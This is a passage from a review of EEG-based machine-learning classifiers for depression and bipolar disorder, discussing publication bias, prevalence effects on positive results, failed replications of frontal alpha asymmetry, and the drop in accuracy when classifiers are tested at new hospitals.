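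Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, put this into a general model. A team with *n* cases obtains an accuracy that varies around the mean

μ = *A* + α*n*^β + ζ/√*n*,

with a standard deviation σ proportional to 1/√*n*. *A* is the accuracy with unlimited data. Because α and β are negative, the second term lowers accuracy in small samples. The third term is the inflation from developing a model on its own test data. If teams publish only results above a threshold γ, the average published accuracy is

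μ + σ φ(*z*)/[1 − Φ(*z*)], where *z* = (γ − μ)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The added term is the inflation from selection.

Saidi and colleagues estimated *A* by fitting the model to published brain-imaging studies, then compared their estimates with later large studies. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimated 88%, and a study with 85,721 samples reported 91%. For schizophrenia, they estimated 73% (interval 70% to 81%), and a study with 1,100 samples reported 80%. For autism, they estimated 87%, but the large study reached only 75%, which is below the estimate's interval. They suggest that the autism classifier could be improved, but the correction may also have removed too little of the inflation. The model makes the strong assumption that all classifiers in a field lie on one learning curve. Saidi and colleagues did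 not apply the model to EEG studies of depression.

In several fields, reported accuracy does fall as sample size grows, as predicted. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found correlations between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and, after excluding one outlier, −0.59 for first-episode psychosis. The evidence for depression is mixed. Flint and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.32 across imaging studies, but Varoquaux saw no decline in the depression studies he plotted, none of which was large.

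Accuracy may be lower in larger samples because of selective publication, or because large samples usually contain more varied patients, who may be harder to classify. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, a meta-analysis of depression studies, found lower accuracy in larger samples but could not tell these explanations apart, though its search of unpublished work gave evidence against publication bias. *Automated classification of depression from structural brain measures* failed to reproduce high accuracies in the UK Biobank, a very large British health study. Its cases were people in the community who reported being depressed, so the sample differed from earlier ones in more than size.

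Evidence of publication bias in EEG research is mixed. *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers for Treatment Response Prediction in Major Depressive Illness*, a meta-analysis of 76 articles by Widge and colleagues, found signs of substantial publication bias. According to *Quantitative Electroencephalography in Guiding Treatment of Major Depression*, which summarises that work, researchers had cross-validated only 6 of 71 markers with reported predictive value. *Resting-state EEG activity in depression*, by Heitmann, Siani and colleagues (2026), found no evidence of publication bias in differences between patients and healthy people. However, their test checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and it has little power with the 6 to 12 studies they could pool for each measure. Selective publication has probably raised the accuracies reported for EEG classifiers, but nobody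 has a reliable estimate of how much.

### When few of the people tested have the disorder

Most diagnostic studies recruit roughly equal numbers of patients and controls. Where the disorder is rarer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people, a smaller share of positive results is right. If π is the share of people tested who have the disorder, the chance that a positive result is right is

(sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

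The table applies this to 10,000 people and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity, assuming both stay the same in every setting.

| Share with the disorder | Correct positives | False positives | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 14.5% | 1,305 | 855 | 60% |
| 8% | 720 | 920 | 44% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Heitmann and colleagues estimate that around 5% of adults worldwide have depression, so in general screening about two in three positive results would be wrong. The 14.5% row is the share of newly diagnosed depression patients whom Wu and colleagues found to have bipolar disorder. A test for bipolar disorder would be much more useful in that group than in the general population, where about one person in 200 has the condition and 4% of positive results would be right.

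False positives might be acceptable if a positive result led only to an interview. At 8% prevalence, 99% of negative results would be correct, but a clinic that assumed everyone was healthy would already be right about 92% of people. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of depression classifiers based on functional MRI, gives an example with more typical performance, in which a positive result raises a person's chance of depression from 20% to 48% and a negative result lowers it to 6%.

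Small samples make these figures very uncertain. If a classifier labels 27 of 30 controls correctly, its true specificity could be from about 74% to 97%. At 90% sensitivity and 8% prevalence, that range means between 23% and 69% of positive results would be correct. A screening programme might be justified at the top of that range, but probably not at the bottom.

### What a pilot study may claim

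Researchers with 30 participants can fairly reply that theirs is a pilot study, and that nobody funds a large trial without one. A pilot can show whether patients tolerate the recording, how much data is lost to artifacts, and whether a larger study is worth running. If the team finalized the classifier before the pilot, it can also show that the classifier does better than guessing. With 15 patients and 15 controls, coin tosses would classify 27 or more people correctly less than once in 200,000 attempts.

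The same result can't show that the classifier is 90% accurate, that it beats a rival with 26 correct answers, or that it is ready for screening. A disappointing pilot is also inconclusive. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% could get only nine of 15 correct, so abandoning a method after such a result could be a mistake.

Pilot studies also need to be published whatever they find. If researchers run a hundred pilots honestly but publish only the best 20, the published results will mislead readers, even if every paper is labeled preliminary. Varoquaux recommends registering the analysis in advance, which lets readers see which results are missing.

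Flint and colleagues' results suggest that a small team can usefully train a simple classifier and share it for others to test on many more people. For teams with little data of their own, Kinahan and colleagues recommend public data, artificial variations on existing recordings, and models pretrained on other data. The last two can improve training but don't add people to the test set. Researchers need roughly 140 patients to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points, and as many controls to measure specificity equally well.

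## Attempts to replicate EEG markers of depression and bipolar disorder

A classifier can work at a new hospital only if the disorder changes the EEG there much as it does in the training data. Researchers looked for such changes decades before they trained neural networks on EEG, usually by comparing patients with controls on one measurement at a time. Replication is easier to judge for these simple markers than for a network, because any team can compute the same number from its own recordings.

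### Frontal alpha asymmetry

Frontal alpha asymmetry compares the strength of alpha waves on the two sides of the forehead. Researchers usually compute it from electrode F3, over the left frontal lobe, and F4, its mirror image on the right:

asymmetry = ln(alpha power at F4) − ln(alpha power at F3).

If alpha power is 10 at F4 and 12 at F3, the asymmetry is ln(10/12) = −0.18. A negative value means more alpha on the left. The asymmetry depends only on the ratio, so a thick skull that weakens both signals by the same factor doesn't change it.

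Alpha tends to be strong where the cortex is less active, so researchers take more alpha on the left to mean less activity there. *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry* (Metzen, Genç and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory behind the marker, which links left frontal activity to approaching things and right frontal activity to withdrawing from them. Depressed people withdraw and lose interest in rewards, so under this theory they should have more alpha on the left and a more negative asymmetry.

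Schaffer and colleagues reported this pattern in 1983 in people grouped by questionnaire score, and many teams later found it in diagnosed patients. Others found it in people who had recovered from depression or had a genetic risk of it, which suggested a lasting vulnerability. Positive results still appear, as in *Predicting Depression Severity in Major Depressive Disorder*, where 45 patients and 45 controls differed at all three pairs of frontal electrodes (p < 0.001 for each).

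Other teams found no difference between depressed patients and controls in frontal alpha asymmetry, and pooling the studies did not reveal one. In *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression* (2017), van der Vinne and colleagues combined 16 studies with 1,883 patients and 2,161 controls. The difference between the group means, divided by the standard deviation within the groups (*d*), was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.090 to 0.075. They had first excluded studies until the remaining ones were statistically compatible, so the interval understates how much results vary across the literature.

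The same team found that the left-right balance of alpha varied with the combination of sex, age and severity, and replicated this in an independent sample. Among severely depressed people over 53, women had more alpha on the right than their healthy peers, and men had more on the left. The theory predicts more on the left for both sexes.

### 270 analyses of one question

An EEG team has to choose a reference electrode, a set of channels, a statistical test and the background variables to adjust for. Each choice usually has several defensible options, but most papers report only one combination. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many defensible combinations and report all the results, so readers can see whether a finding depends on these choices.

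Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues (2021) tested for a link between frontal alpha asymmetry and depression in *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders*, using resting EEG recordings of 388 people from five studies. They compared groups or looked for a relationship between asymmetry and questionnaire scores. They used selected electrode pairs, all frontal electrodes, or estimates of where in the brain the signal arose. They ran every analysis with and without adjustment for background variables such as age, sex and education, for a total of 270 analyses.

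Thirteen of the 270 analyses were significant at the 5% level, compared with an average of 13.5 expected if no relationship existed. Six of the 13 were in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, and two showed no asymmetry. Because the analyses reuse the same people, their results are correlated, so a count of 13 is weaker evidence than it would be from 270 separate experiments.

The next table gives *d* at F3 and F4 for the four samples with diagnosed patients. The theory predicts negative values.

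| Sample | Patients, controls | Average reference | Current source density |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 29, 22 | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| III | 27, 21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| IV | 22, 72 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| V | 24, 29 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

With the average reference, sample I and the public MODMA collection (sample V) both gave significant results, but in opposite directions. Either result would have been publishable on its own.

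The journal's reviewers had objected to an earlier version with 81 analyses of three samples. They argued that each sample was too small to detect a modest effect and that more analyses could not change that. Kołodziej and colleagues agreed, added two public datasets and also pooled the participants. For the pooled 102 patients and 144 controls, *d* was 0.147 (interval −0.111 to 0.396), opposite to the direction the theory predicted. After adjustment for background variables, it was −0.011 (−0.264 to 0.244). A moderate or strong effect is therefore unlikely, at least in patients like these, more than half of whom had mild depression, but a small effect is still possible.

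### What a small effect is worth

A newer meta-analysis, *Meta analysis of resting frontal alpha asymmetry as a biomarker of depression* (Luo, Tang and Fan, 2025), pooled 23 studies with 1,928 patients and 2,604 controls and did find a small but statistically significant difference.

This need not contradict the multiverse analysis. The standard error of *d* is roughly √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀), where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two groups. It is 0.28 for two groups of 25, 0.13 for the pooled sample of Kołodziej and colleagues, and 0.03 for the group sizes in the new meta-analysis. If the true effect were 0.2, a study with 25 people per group would reach significance about 11% of the time, and the pooled sample about 34% of the time. The meta-analysis would almost always detect it if the effect were similar across studies.

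The two meta-analyses are harder to reconcile because the earlier one was also large. Luo and colleagues included studies that used any of three frontal electrode pairs, while the 2017 team required F3 and F4 and dropped studies that disagreed with the rest. Selective publication could also produce a small average effect where none exists. According to Kołodziej and colleagues, larger studies in the 2017 data were less likely to report large effects, and the largest, with 1,008 patients and 336 controls, found no diagnostic value.

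For diagnosis, it hardly matters which meta-analysis is right. Suppose that the marker follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. The difference between a random patient and a random control then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, in units of that spread. The chance that the patient has the more depressed-looking value is therefore

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability. With equal groups and the best threshold, the accuracy is Φ(*d*/2).

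| *d* | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 82% |

With a *d* of 0.2, the marker would classify 108 of 200 people correctly, compared with an average of 100 for coin tosses. A meta-analysis of thousands of people can firmly establish a group difference this small, but the difference would still be of little use for classifying an individual.

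### How a marker changes its size or sign

An EEG amplifier measures the voltage between two points, so the signal "at F3" depends on what the researchers subtract from it. Suppose alpha waves are in step everywhere, with an amplitude of 5 at F3 and 4 at F4. Power is the square of amplitude, so if the reference point carries no alpha, the asymmetry is ln(16/25) = −0.45. If the reference carries alpha with an amplitude of 10, the differences are 5 at F3 and 6 at F4, and the asymmetry becomes ln(36/25) = +0.36. The same brain activity now gives a healthy-looking value instead of a depressed-looking one.

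The average reference subtracts the mean of all electrodes from each one, and that mean depends on how many electrodes there are and where they sit. Current source density compares each electrode with its neighbours, which suppresses activity that has spread from far away. Strong alpha sources at the back of the head also reach the frontal electrodes. Kołodziej and colleagues cite a study that separated alpha activity into 380 components and located only four of them in the frontal lobes. "Frontal" asymmetry may therefore partly reflect alpha spreading unevenly from the back of the head. Some specialists recommend current source density for that reason. But almost every significant or nearly significant result in the multiverse analysis disappeared when the team used it, and they suspect that it may make real effects harder to detect.

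The choice of electrodes also matters. *Alpha oscillatory dysregulation* compared depressed patients with suicidal thoughts, depressed patients without them, and controls. The two patient groups differed from each other at Fp1 and Fp2, just above the eyes, but neither differed significantly from the controls there. The three groups did not differ at F3 and F4 or at F7 and F8.

Averaging over the whole alpha band can hide an effect. In sample IV, patients had less power than controls at 8–9 Hz and more at 10.5–12 Hz, and these differences would largely cancel in an average over 8–13 Hz. They were similar on both sides of the head, so they were not evidence of asymmetry, and they did not recur in the other samples. Adjusting for background variables can also change the conclusion. The patients in sample V had less education than the controls, and when the team tested all frontal electrodes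 together, the difference between the groups was no longer significant after adjustment. In sample I, adjustment made a non-significant result significant.

### Reliability and validity

A marker has test-retest reliability if the same person gets about the same value on two occasions, and diagnostic validity if the value tracks the disorder. A marker can be reliable without being valid. For example, fingerprints are extremely reliable but can't be used to diagnose depression.

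Earlier studies suggested that frontal alpha asymmetry was fairly reliable. Metzen and colleagues list correlations of 0.53 to 0.66 over three weeks in healthy people and 0.61 over three months in depressed people, though most of the samples were small. *Regional electroencephalogram (EEG) alpha power and asymmetry in older adults* found intraclass correlations of 0.65 to 0.91 for asymmetry in various regions within a single session, with eyes closed. An intraclass correlation is 1 if each person's two values are identical, and near 0 if they are no more alike than values from different people.

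A much larger study found less stability. Van der Vinne, Vollebregt and colleagues (2019), in *Stability of frontal alpha asymmetry in depressed patients during antidepressant treatment*, recorded 453 patients before and after eight weeks on an antidepressant. The intraclass correlation was only 0.276, which means that patients' asymmetry changed a great deal relative to one another. The team called the marker moderately stable, and the average asymmetry did not change significantly, but an average can stay the same while individual values change.

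One reason is that asymmetry is a difference between two similar numbers, and subtracting them removes most of what they share but keeps the measurement errors of both. If the left and right measurements vary equally, each have a reliability of *r*, and correlate at *c*, their difference has a reliability of (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With *r* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.90, that is only 0.5.

This noise could be hiding a real effect, but it can't explain the 2017 result. Noise widens the spread within each group, so the observed *d* is the true *d* multiplied by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.276, a true effect of 0.4 would look like 0.21, and longer or repeated recordings might recover some of the loss. Yet even if every study in the 2017 meta-analysis had such poor reliability, correcting for it would move the lower end of the interval only from −0.09 to −0.17.

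There is also direct evidence against asymmetry as a measure of current illness. During the eight weeks, the patients' average score on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression, fell from 21.6 to 9.0, but the change in a patient's asymmetry was almost unrelated to the change in that score (*r* = 0.04). Asymmetry could still reflect a lasting vulnerability to depression, but then it should distinguish people who become depressed from people who don't, and the comparisons with controls show little sign of this.

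Asymmetry may be better at predicting who will respond to treatment. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, women who responded to SSRI antidepressants had more alpha on the right before treatment. Van der Vinne and colleagues found the same pattern in the week-eight recordings (one-tailed p = 0.028). These were some of the same women, so the result shows that the pattern persisted, but it isn't an independent replication.

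High reliability can even do harm in machine learning, since stable differences between people are what make identity confounding possible.

### Other markers of depression

The newest meta-analysis of resting EEG, by Heitmann and colleagues, also covers the strength of each frequency band. The table gives the pooled effect for each band and, from a wider set of studies, how many found higher values, no difference, or lower values in patients.

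| Measure | Studies pooled | Effect (95% interval) | Higher, no difference, lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta power | 6 | 0.17 (−0.41 to 0.74) | 6, 5, 2 |
| Theta power | 9 | 0.22 (−0.19 to 0.63) | 5, 9, 2 |
| Alpha power | 12 | 0.50 (−0.07 to 1.08) | 4, 9, 4 |
| Beta power | 6 | 0.52 (−0.06 to 0.98, as printed) | 7, 8, 0 |
| Frontal alpha asymmetry | 9 | −0.08 (−0.87 to 0.71) | 1, 7, 6 |

Only beta power differed significantly. Its printed interval includes zero, but the minus sign is probably a misprint, because an interval from 0.06 to 0.98 would be centred on the effect size of 0.52. The decision trees of Ugail, Howard and colleagues also relied most on beta in the Malaysian recordings. Beta power is the best candidate for a replicated marker, and an effect of 0.52 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.64.

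Even the beta finding warrants caution. The size of the effect varied widely across the six studies, and when a study reported several brain regions, Heitmann and colleagues used the most significant result, which favours false positives. Many studies did not control for medication, so sedatives could explain part of the increase. None of the six studies that tested for a relationship between beta power and the severity of depression found one. Similar increases occur in chronic pain and fatigue. *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders* (Newson and Thiagarajan, 2019), a review of 184 studies, likewise found that changes in power across frequency bands overlap between disorders and vary within each of them.

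Some of the disagreement between studies may come from differences between their patients. Mähler and Reichenbach (2025), in *Beyond the label "major depressive disorder"*, reviewed 66 recent studies and found wide differences in age, diagnostic procedure and medication, which most analyses ignored. A marker might be present in some kinds of patient but not others. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs testing in new samples, since a researcher can nearly always find some subgroup in which a failed marker worked. New samples are scarcer than the number of papers suggests, because 32 of the 66 studies used only public datasets.

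Evidence of replication is even more limited for connectivity between brain regions and for measures of complexity, such as entropy. Teams measure connectivity in so many ways that their results are hard to pool, and Heitmann and colleagues left it out. The three-part connectivity and asymmetry marker of Zhang, Kan and colleagues and the entropy measures of Hwang and colleagues still need to be tested in new people.

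### Bipolar disorder

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural oscillation in bipolar disorder*, found only ten studies that compared resting band power in bipolar patients and healthy people, one of which had seven patients. Theta power was higher in patients in six studies and no different in two. Beta power was higher in five and no different in four, and alpha power was higher in four and lower in four.

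Medication can't fully explain the conflicting alpha results. Only two of the ten studies controlled for it, and their results also conflicted. One found lower alpha in 18 adults between episodes, and the other found higher alpha in 21 adolescents who were hypomanic or depressed. Age or mood could account for the difference, but two small studies aren't enough to determine which.

The more consistent findings in bipolar disorder, higher theta and beta, resemble the changes reported in depression, so they would do little to distinguish the two disorders. Yanagi, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive gamma and beta oscillations in manic states*, link strong fast rhythms to mania across several diagnoses. Even a real marker of mania could fail to identify bipolar disorder in a patient who is currently depressed.

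Evidence on EEG connectivity in bipolar disorder is scarce. The 2017 review *Alterations of Intrinsic Brain Connectivity Patterns in Depression and Bipolar Disorders* based its account on a single study and called for more. In 2023, *The role of neuronal network synchronization as a potential biomarker* (Mnif, Smaoui and colleagues) still described studies of EEG power and coherence in the disorder as rare.

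Two Korean studies tested whether EEG could predict which patients with depression would later be diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Shim (2024), in *Endogenous phenotype of diagnostic transition from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder*, recorded 68 patients with depression, 17 of whom later received a bipolar diagnosis. A classifier based on band power and estimated activity inside the brain was right about 55 of the 68 (80.88%), including 13 of the 17 who converted. Predicting "depression" for everyone would have been right about 51 but missed all 17. Hwang and colleagues, whose patients came from the same hospital and may overlap with Shim's, averaged an AUC of only 0.573 on this task. The two studies used different features, so this is not strictly a failed replication, but it is a reason to doubt Shim's higher figure.

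### Can a network combine weak markers into a strong one?

Supporters of deep learning can reply that these results matter little, because a network doesn't depend on any single marker. In principle they are right. If *k* markers each have an effect size of *d* and are independent within each group, their sum has an effect size of *d*√*k*. Eighty-two markers with a *d* of 0.2, each nearly useless alone, would together reach an AUC of 0.90.

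EEG markers are rarely independent, because the same rhythm reaches many electrodes. If every pair has a correlation of *c* within the groups, the effect of the sum is

*d*√[*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)],

which can never exceed *d*/√*c*. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, an unlimited number of these markers would reach an AUC of just 0.67. A network can do better than a plain sum when the correlations are uneven. Suppose that one marker has an effect of 0.2 and a second has none, but the two share most of their noise, with a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting the right multiple of the second from the first raises the effect to 0.46. Tests of single markers would have discarded the second one.

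To use these markers, the network must learn from its training data whether each is higher or lower in patients than in controls. In a sample the size of the Malaysian collection (34 patients and 30 controls), a marker with a true effect of 0.2 would show the wrong direction about 21% of the time. If a network gave 82 such independent markers equal weight and got 21% of the directions wrong, its AUC would be about 0.77 instead of 0.90. Markers whose direction truly differs between samples, as asymmetry may between samples I and V, would lower the AUC further.

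A few strong differences, rather than many weak ones, seem to separate the patients from the controls in the Malaysian data. Under the same normal model, the AUC of 0.986 that Ugail, Howard and colleagues reported for unseen people corresponds to an effect size of about 3.1, six times the pooled effect for beta power. Their trees also kept a balanced accuracy of 90.8% with only five features. If depression itself caused such strong differences, other teams should have found single markers of similar strength in their own patients, but the meta-analyses contain nothing close. Much of the score therefore probably comes from something particular to those 56 people or to the way the hospital recorded them.

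## Tests on new hospitals, new patients and uncertain diagnoses

If the high scores on the Malaysian recordings depend on how one hospital chose and recorded its participants, a classifier trained on that hospital's data should do much worse elsewhere. Researchers test this with external validation, in which they fix the classifier's features, weights and threshold, then apply it to people whom another team recruited and recorded, often with different equipment.

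A subject-wise split can't replace a test at another hospital. Suppose a hospital records its patients on a ward and its volunteers in a laboratory, and the wiring on the ward adds a faint hum to the recordings. The recordings of held-out patients contain the hum too, so a classifier that detects it will pass a properly done subject-wise test. The hum is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not where the classifier will be used. At a second hospital, where the hum is missing or present in both groups, the score would fall.

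External validation doesn't catch every shortcut. If depressed patients at most hospitals take sedatives and the controls don't, a classifier that detects sedative use will also pass at a new hospital. To rule that out, researchers need unmedicated patients, or controls who take the same drugs.

### Small external tests with high scores

In *Compact Deep Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Classification from Resting-State EEG*, Uyulan (2026) trained two small networks on one-second segments from 92 people and tested them on 20 others, half of them depressed. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.4% to 93.7% for one network and from 95.3% to 94.7% for the other.

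These figures are accuracies per segment, since an accuracy based on 20 people would be a multiple of 5%. Even if a network had classified 19 of the 20 people correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from 76% to 99%. Uyulan's abstract describes all 112 recordings as one retrospective dataset, so it is unclear whether the 20 came from another hospital. Uyulan calls for validation at multiple centres, with results counted by participant.

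Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Depression Recognition Network Based on Brain Functional Connectivity*, used recordings made while people looked at emotional faces. Their network reached 98.7% on MODMA, the public collection from Lanzhou, and 96.13% on 26 patients and 26 controls at another hospital, which used a different recording system. But they don't say whether they applied the trained network unchanged or retrained it on the new recordings. If they retrained it, the second figure shows that the method works when trained separately on each dataset, but doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one works on the other.

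*Applying Deep Learning on a Few EEG Electrodes during Resting State* rightly notes that a model needs an external test because it may have learned noise that happened to differ between the two groups. The researchers applied their models to the public PREDICT collection, but they kept only 30 depressed participants with high questionnaire scores, averaging 25, and compared them with 75 controls who averaged less than 2. A good result on this sample would still leave the models untested on people with intermediate scores.

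### From one public collection to another

*Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative external test, in which 17 existing models were trained on the Malaysian recordings and tested on the Lanzhou recordings. In ten-fold subject-wise tests within the Malaysian collection, the models classified 85% to 94% of people correctly. On the Lanzhou recordings, their accuracy was 46% to 60%. Calling everyone healthy would have been correct for 55% of the 53 people in the Lanzhou collection.

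A badly placed threshold can't explain most of this drop, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and was only 0.47 to 0.61. Some models did call nearly everyone healthy and others nearly everyone depressed, which suggests that the scores had shifted between collections. Four further methods designed to reduce differences between collections did little better, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.61.

The team's own method starts from healthy people. Two models learn only from the healthy recordings in the training collection. One compresses a recording into a limited set of patterns and rebuilds it, and the other removes noise that the researchers have added. Both should do worse on EEG unlike the healthy examples, so their errors measure how far a recording departs from them. The simpler version, S-NDD, combines the errors in one number,

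*S* = 0.7 *D*₁ + 0.3 *D*₂,

where *D*₁ is the rebuilding error and *D*₂ the noise-removal error. It gives this number to a classifier along with features from an ordinary EEG network. The other version, F-NDD, keeps a separate deviation for each of 456 spectral and correlation features.

The table gives accuracy and AUC for some of the models. InceptionNet is another convolutional network, and BrainOmni is a model pretrained on other EEG data.

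| Model | New people, Malaysia | Malaysia to Lanzhou | Lanzhou to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 91.7%, 0.957 | 50.3%, 0.512 | 79.1%, 0.911 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.5%, 0.942 | 55.2%, 0.499 | 83.7%, 0.917 |
| InceptionNet | 91.9%, 0.956 | 53.5%, 0.496 | 34.1%, 0.325 |
| BrainOmni | 94.2%, 0.976 | 54.6%, 0.554 | 57.4%, 0.686 |
| S-NDD | 96.7%, 0.990 | 78.5%, 0.793 | 83.0%, 0.886 |
| F-NDD | 97.5%, 0.988 | 68.2%, 0.701 | 89.2%, 0.942 |

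S-NDD's 78.5% on the Lanzhou recordings is the best evidence here that the two collections share some EEG signs of depression. If that figure means 42 of 53 people, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 88%. The team developed and compared its methods on these two collections, so the result needs to be tested on a third.

For the tests in the last column, and for F-NDD in the other direction, the team first adjusted each model's scores using recordings of healthy people from the new collection, whom they then left out of the test. The adjustment subtracts a typical healthy score and divides by the spread. It can't change the order of a single model's scores, so it can improve accuracy but not AUC. The percentages in this column fit a test group of 43 people, 28 of them depressed, so calling everyone depressed would have been 65% accurate.

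EEGNet may have performed at chance in one direction and reached an AUC of 0.911 in the other because the Malaysian patients and controls differ strongly in some respect that has little to do with depression. A rule learned in Lanzhou could then rank the patients far above or far below the controls, and which of the two happened would be a matter of chance. Across all the methods the team trained on Lanzhou data and tested on Malaysian data, AUCs range from 0.19 to 0.94. For a useless classifier and a group of this size, AUC should vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of only about 0.09. The wide range fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

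The collections also differ in ways that might make even a valid classifier fail. The Malaysian team recorded from 19 electrodes and the Lanzhou team from 128, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 19 by interpolation. The patients may differ in severity and treatment. A hospital that bought such a classifier would face the same differences, so the low scores are a fair estimate of how well these models would perform there without adjustment. They are weaker evidence about whether EEG contains signs of depression.

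### Several hospitals in one sample

Larger studies have recruited patients at several hospitals. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Resting-State EEG Signal for Major Depressive Disorder Detection*, recorded 200 patients from four Taiwanese medical centres and 200 controls from the surrounding communities. They used data from 280 of these people to select from 1,859 features, and reached 91.07% accuracy in cross-validation. Their classifier was correct for 101 of the other 120 people (84.16%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 90%).

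This is among the strongest results in the field. Each centre contributed both patients and controls, so recognising the centre would have helped a classifier very little. All four centres used the same equipment and procedure, and the team held out individual people rather than a whole centre, so the seven-point drop probably reflects the search through features rather than a change of hospital. Performance at a fifth hospital with another amplifier is unknown. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the amplifiers.

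Pooling hospitals can also introduce a shortcut. The 67.5% accuracy on 203 patients and 146 controls, reported in *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response*, came from six datasets in which the balance of patients and controls varied widely:

| Dataset | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig I | 6 | 32 |
| Leipzig II | 15 | 17 |
| Prague I and II | 57 | 0 |
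| Ottawa | 14 | 43 |
| CAN-BIND (Canada) | 111 | 54 |

A program that could identify only the dataset, and labelled everyone in Prague and CAN-BIND "depressed" and everyone else "healthy", would correctly classify 168 of the 203 patients (83%) and 92 of the 146 controls (63%). On a test set with equal numbers of patients and controls, like the one in this study, its expected accuracy would be 73%, higher than the network's.

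The researchers reduced every recording to the same ten electrodes and sampling rate, which removes some clues to its origin. The network may not have used the remaining clues, but we can't tell from the score whether it did. A test that held out one whole dataset at a time would be more informative, although the Prague dataset has no controls and so could only be used to measure sensitivity.

In *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*, a depression classifier based on brain imaging was 66% accurate on the data used to develop it and 66% accurate on an independent dataset, with an AUC of 0.74. That accuracy is too low for diagnosis, but it is a more dependable estimate than 95% accuracy measured at one hospital.

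### Clear-cut patients and healthy volunteers

A classifier can also fail at its own hospital if the study left out people who are hard to diagnose. Sun and colleagues report that in the main Lanzhou EEG sample, patients averaged 19.3 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire and controls 2.7. Many uncertain cases would score around the usual cutoff of 10. Wu, Huang and colleagues excluded patients with any other psychiatric diagnosis and controls with any history of mental disorder. The Malaysian collection contains only depressed and healthy people, so, as Ugail and colleagues point out, nobody can use it to test whether a classifier distinguishes depression from anxiety, insomnia or bipolar disorder.

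These choices make sense in an early study, because a method that can't separate the clearest cases is unlikely to separate the others. But the specificity they produce applies only to healthy people. As an invented example, suppose a classifier detects 90% of depressed patients and clears 90% of healthy volunteers, but clears only 40% of people with other psychiatric conditions. In a clinic where 40 of every 100 people have depression, 40 have another condition and 20 are well, it would classify 70 correctly, rather than the 90 expected if it cleared everyone without depression at the same rate as healthy volunteers. Of the 62 people it flagged, 26 would not have depression. A classifier that responds to poor sleep or general distress would wrongly flag people with other conditions in this way.

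Some teams tried to limit the effects of medication. Wu, Huang and colleagues excluded people who had recently taken anticonvulsants such as clonazepam. Sun and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken a psychiatric drug in the previous two weeks, though they acknowledge that earlier treatment may still affect the EEG. Treatment can also reveal a bipolar diagnosis. If bipolar patients take lithium and unipolar patients take antidepressants, a classifier can separate them by the effects of the drugs, and will still do so at any hospital where doctors prescribe the same way. It would then be useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed or treated. The study of unmedicated Korean patients avoided this problem, and EEG alone reached an AUC of only 0.667.

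Datasets also differ in how they define "depressed". *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) notes that the Malaysian and Lanzhou teams relied on a clinical diagnosis, while PREDICT groups people by their score on the Beck Depression Inventory. Scores below 7 counted as healthy and those above as patients, according to *Cross-Subject Depression Level Classification Using EEG Signals with a Sample Confidence Method* (2025). Women were a minority in the Malaysian and Lanzhou samples but made up 74 of the 121 participants in PREDICT. If a classifier fails to transfer between such datasets, the cause could be the brain signal, the equipment, the participants or the definition, and a single performance score can't separate these causes.

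### A disorder whose EEG signs did carry over

EEG classifiers can sometimes work despite differences between hospitals. Belloli, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers*, studied 739 people at centres in Argentina, Chile, Turkey, Colombia and Brazil, whose equipment ranged from 21 to 128 electrodes. They summarised each recording with 92 numbers and used an ensemble of decision trees with its default settings, so tuning could not leak information. They tested it within each centre, on all centres mixed together, and on one centre after training on the others.

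For Alzheimer's disease against healthy ageing, AUC within the centres was between 0.74 and 0.83, and it stayed about the same when the team held out a whole centre. The classifier relied mainly on weaker variation in alpha waves and stronger slow waves, both familiar signs of the disease. People whom it considered more likely to have Alzheimer's also did worse on cognitive tests, even after adjustment for age, sex and education. (The network that Brookshire and colleagues tested had found nothing in Alzheimer's patients that carried over to new people, so its failure was evidently not a limit of EEG.)

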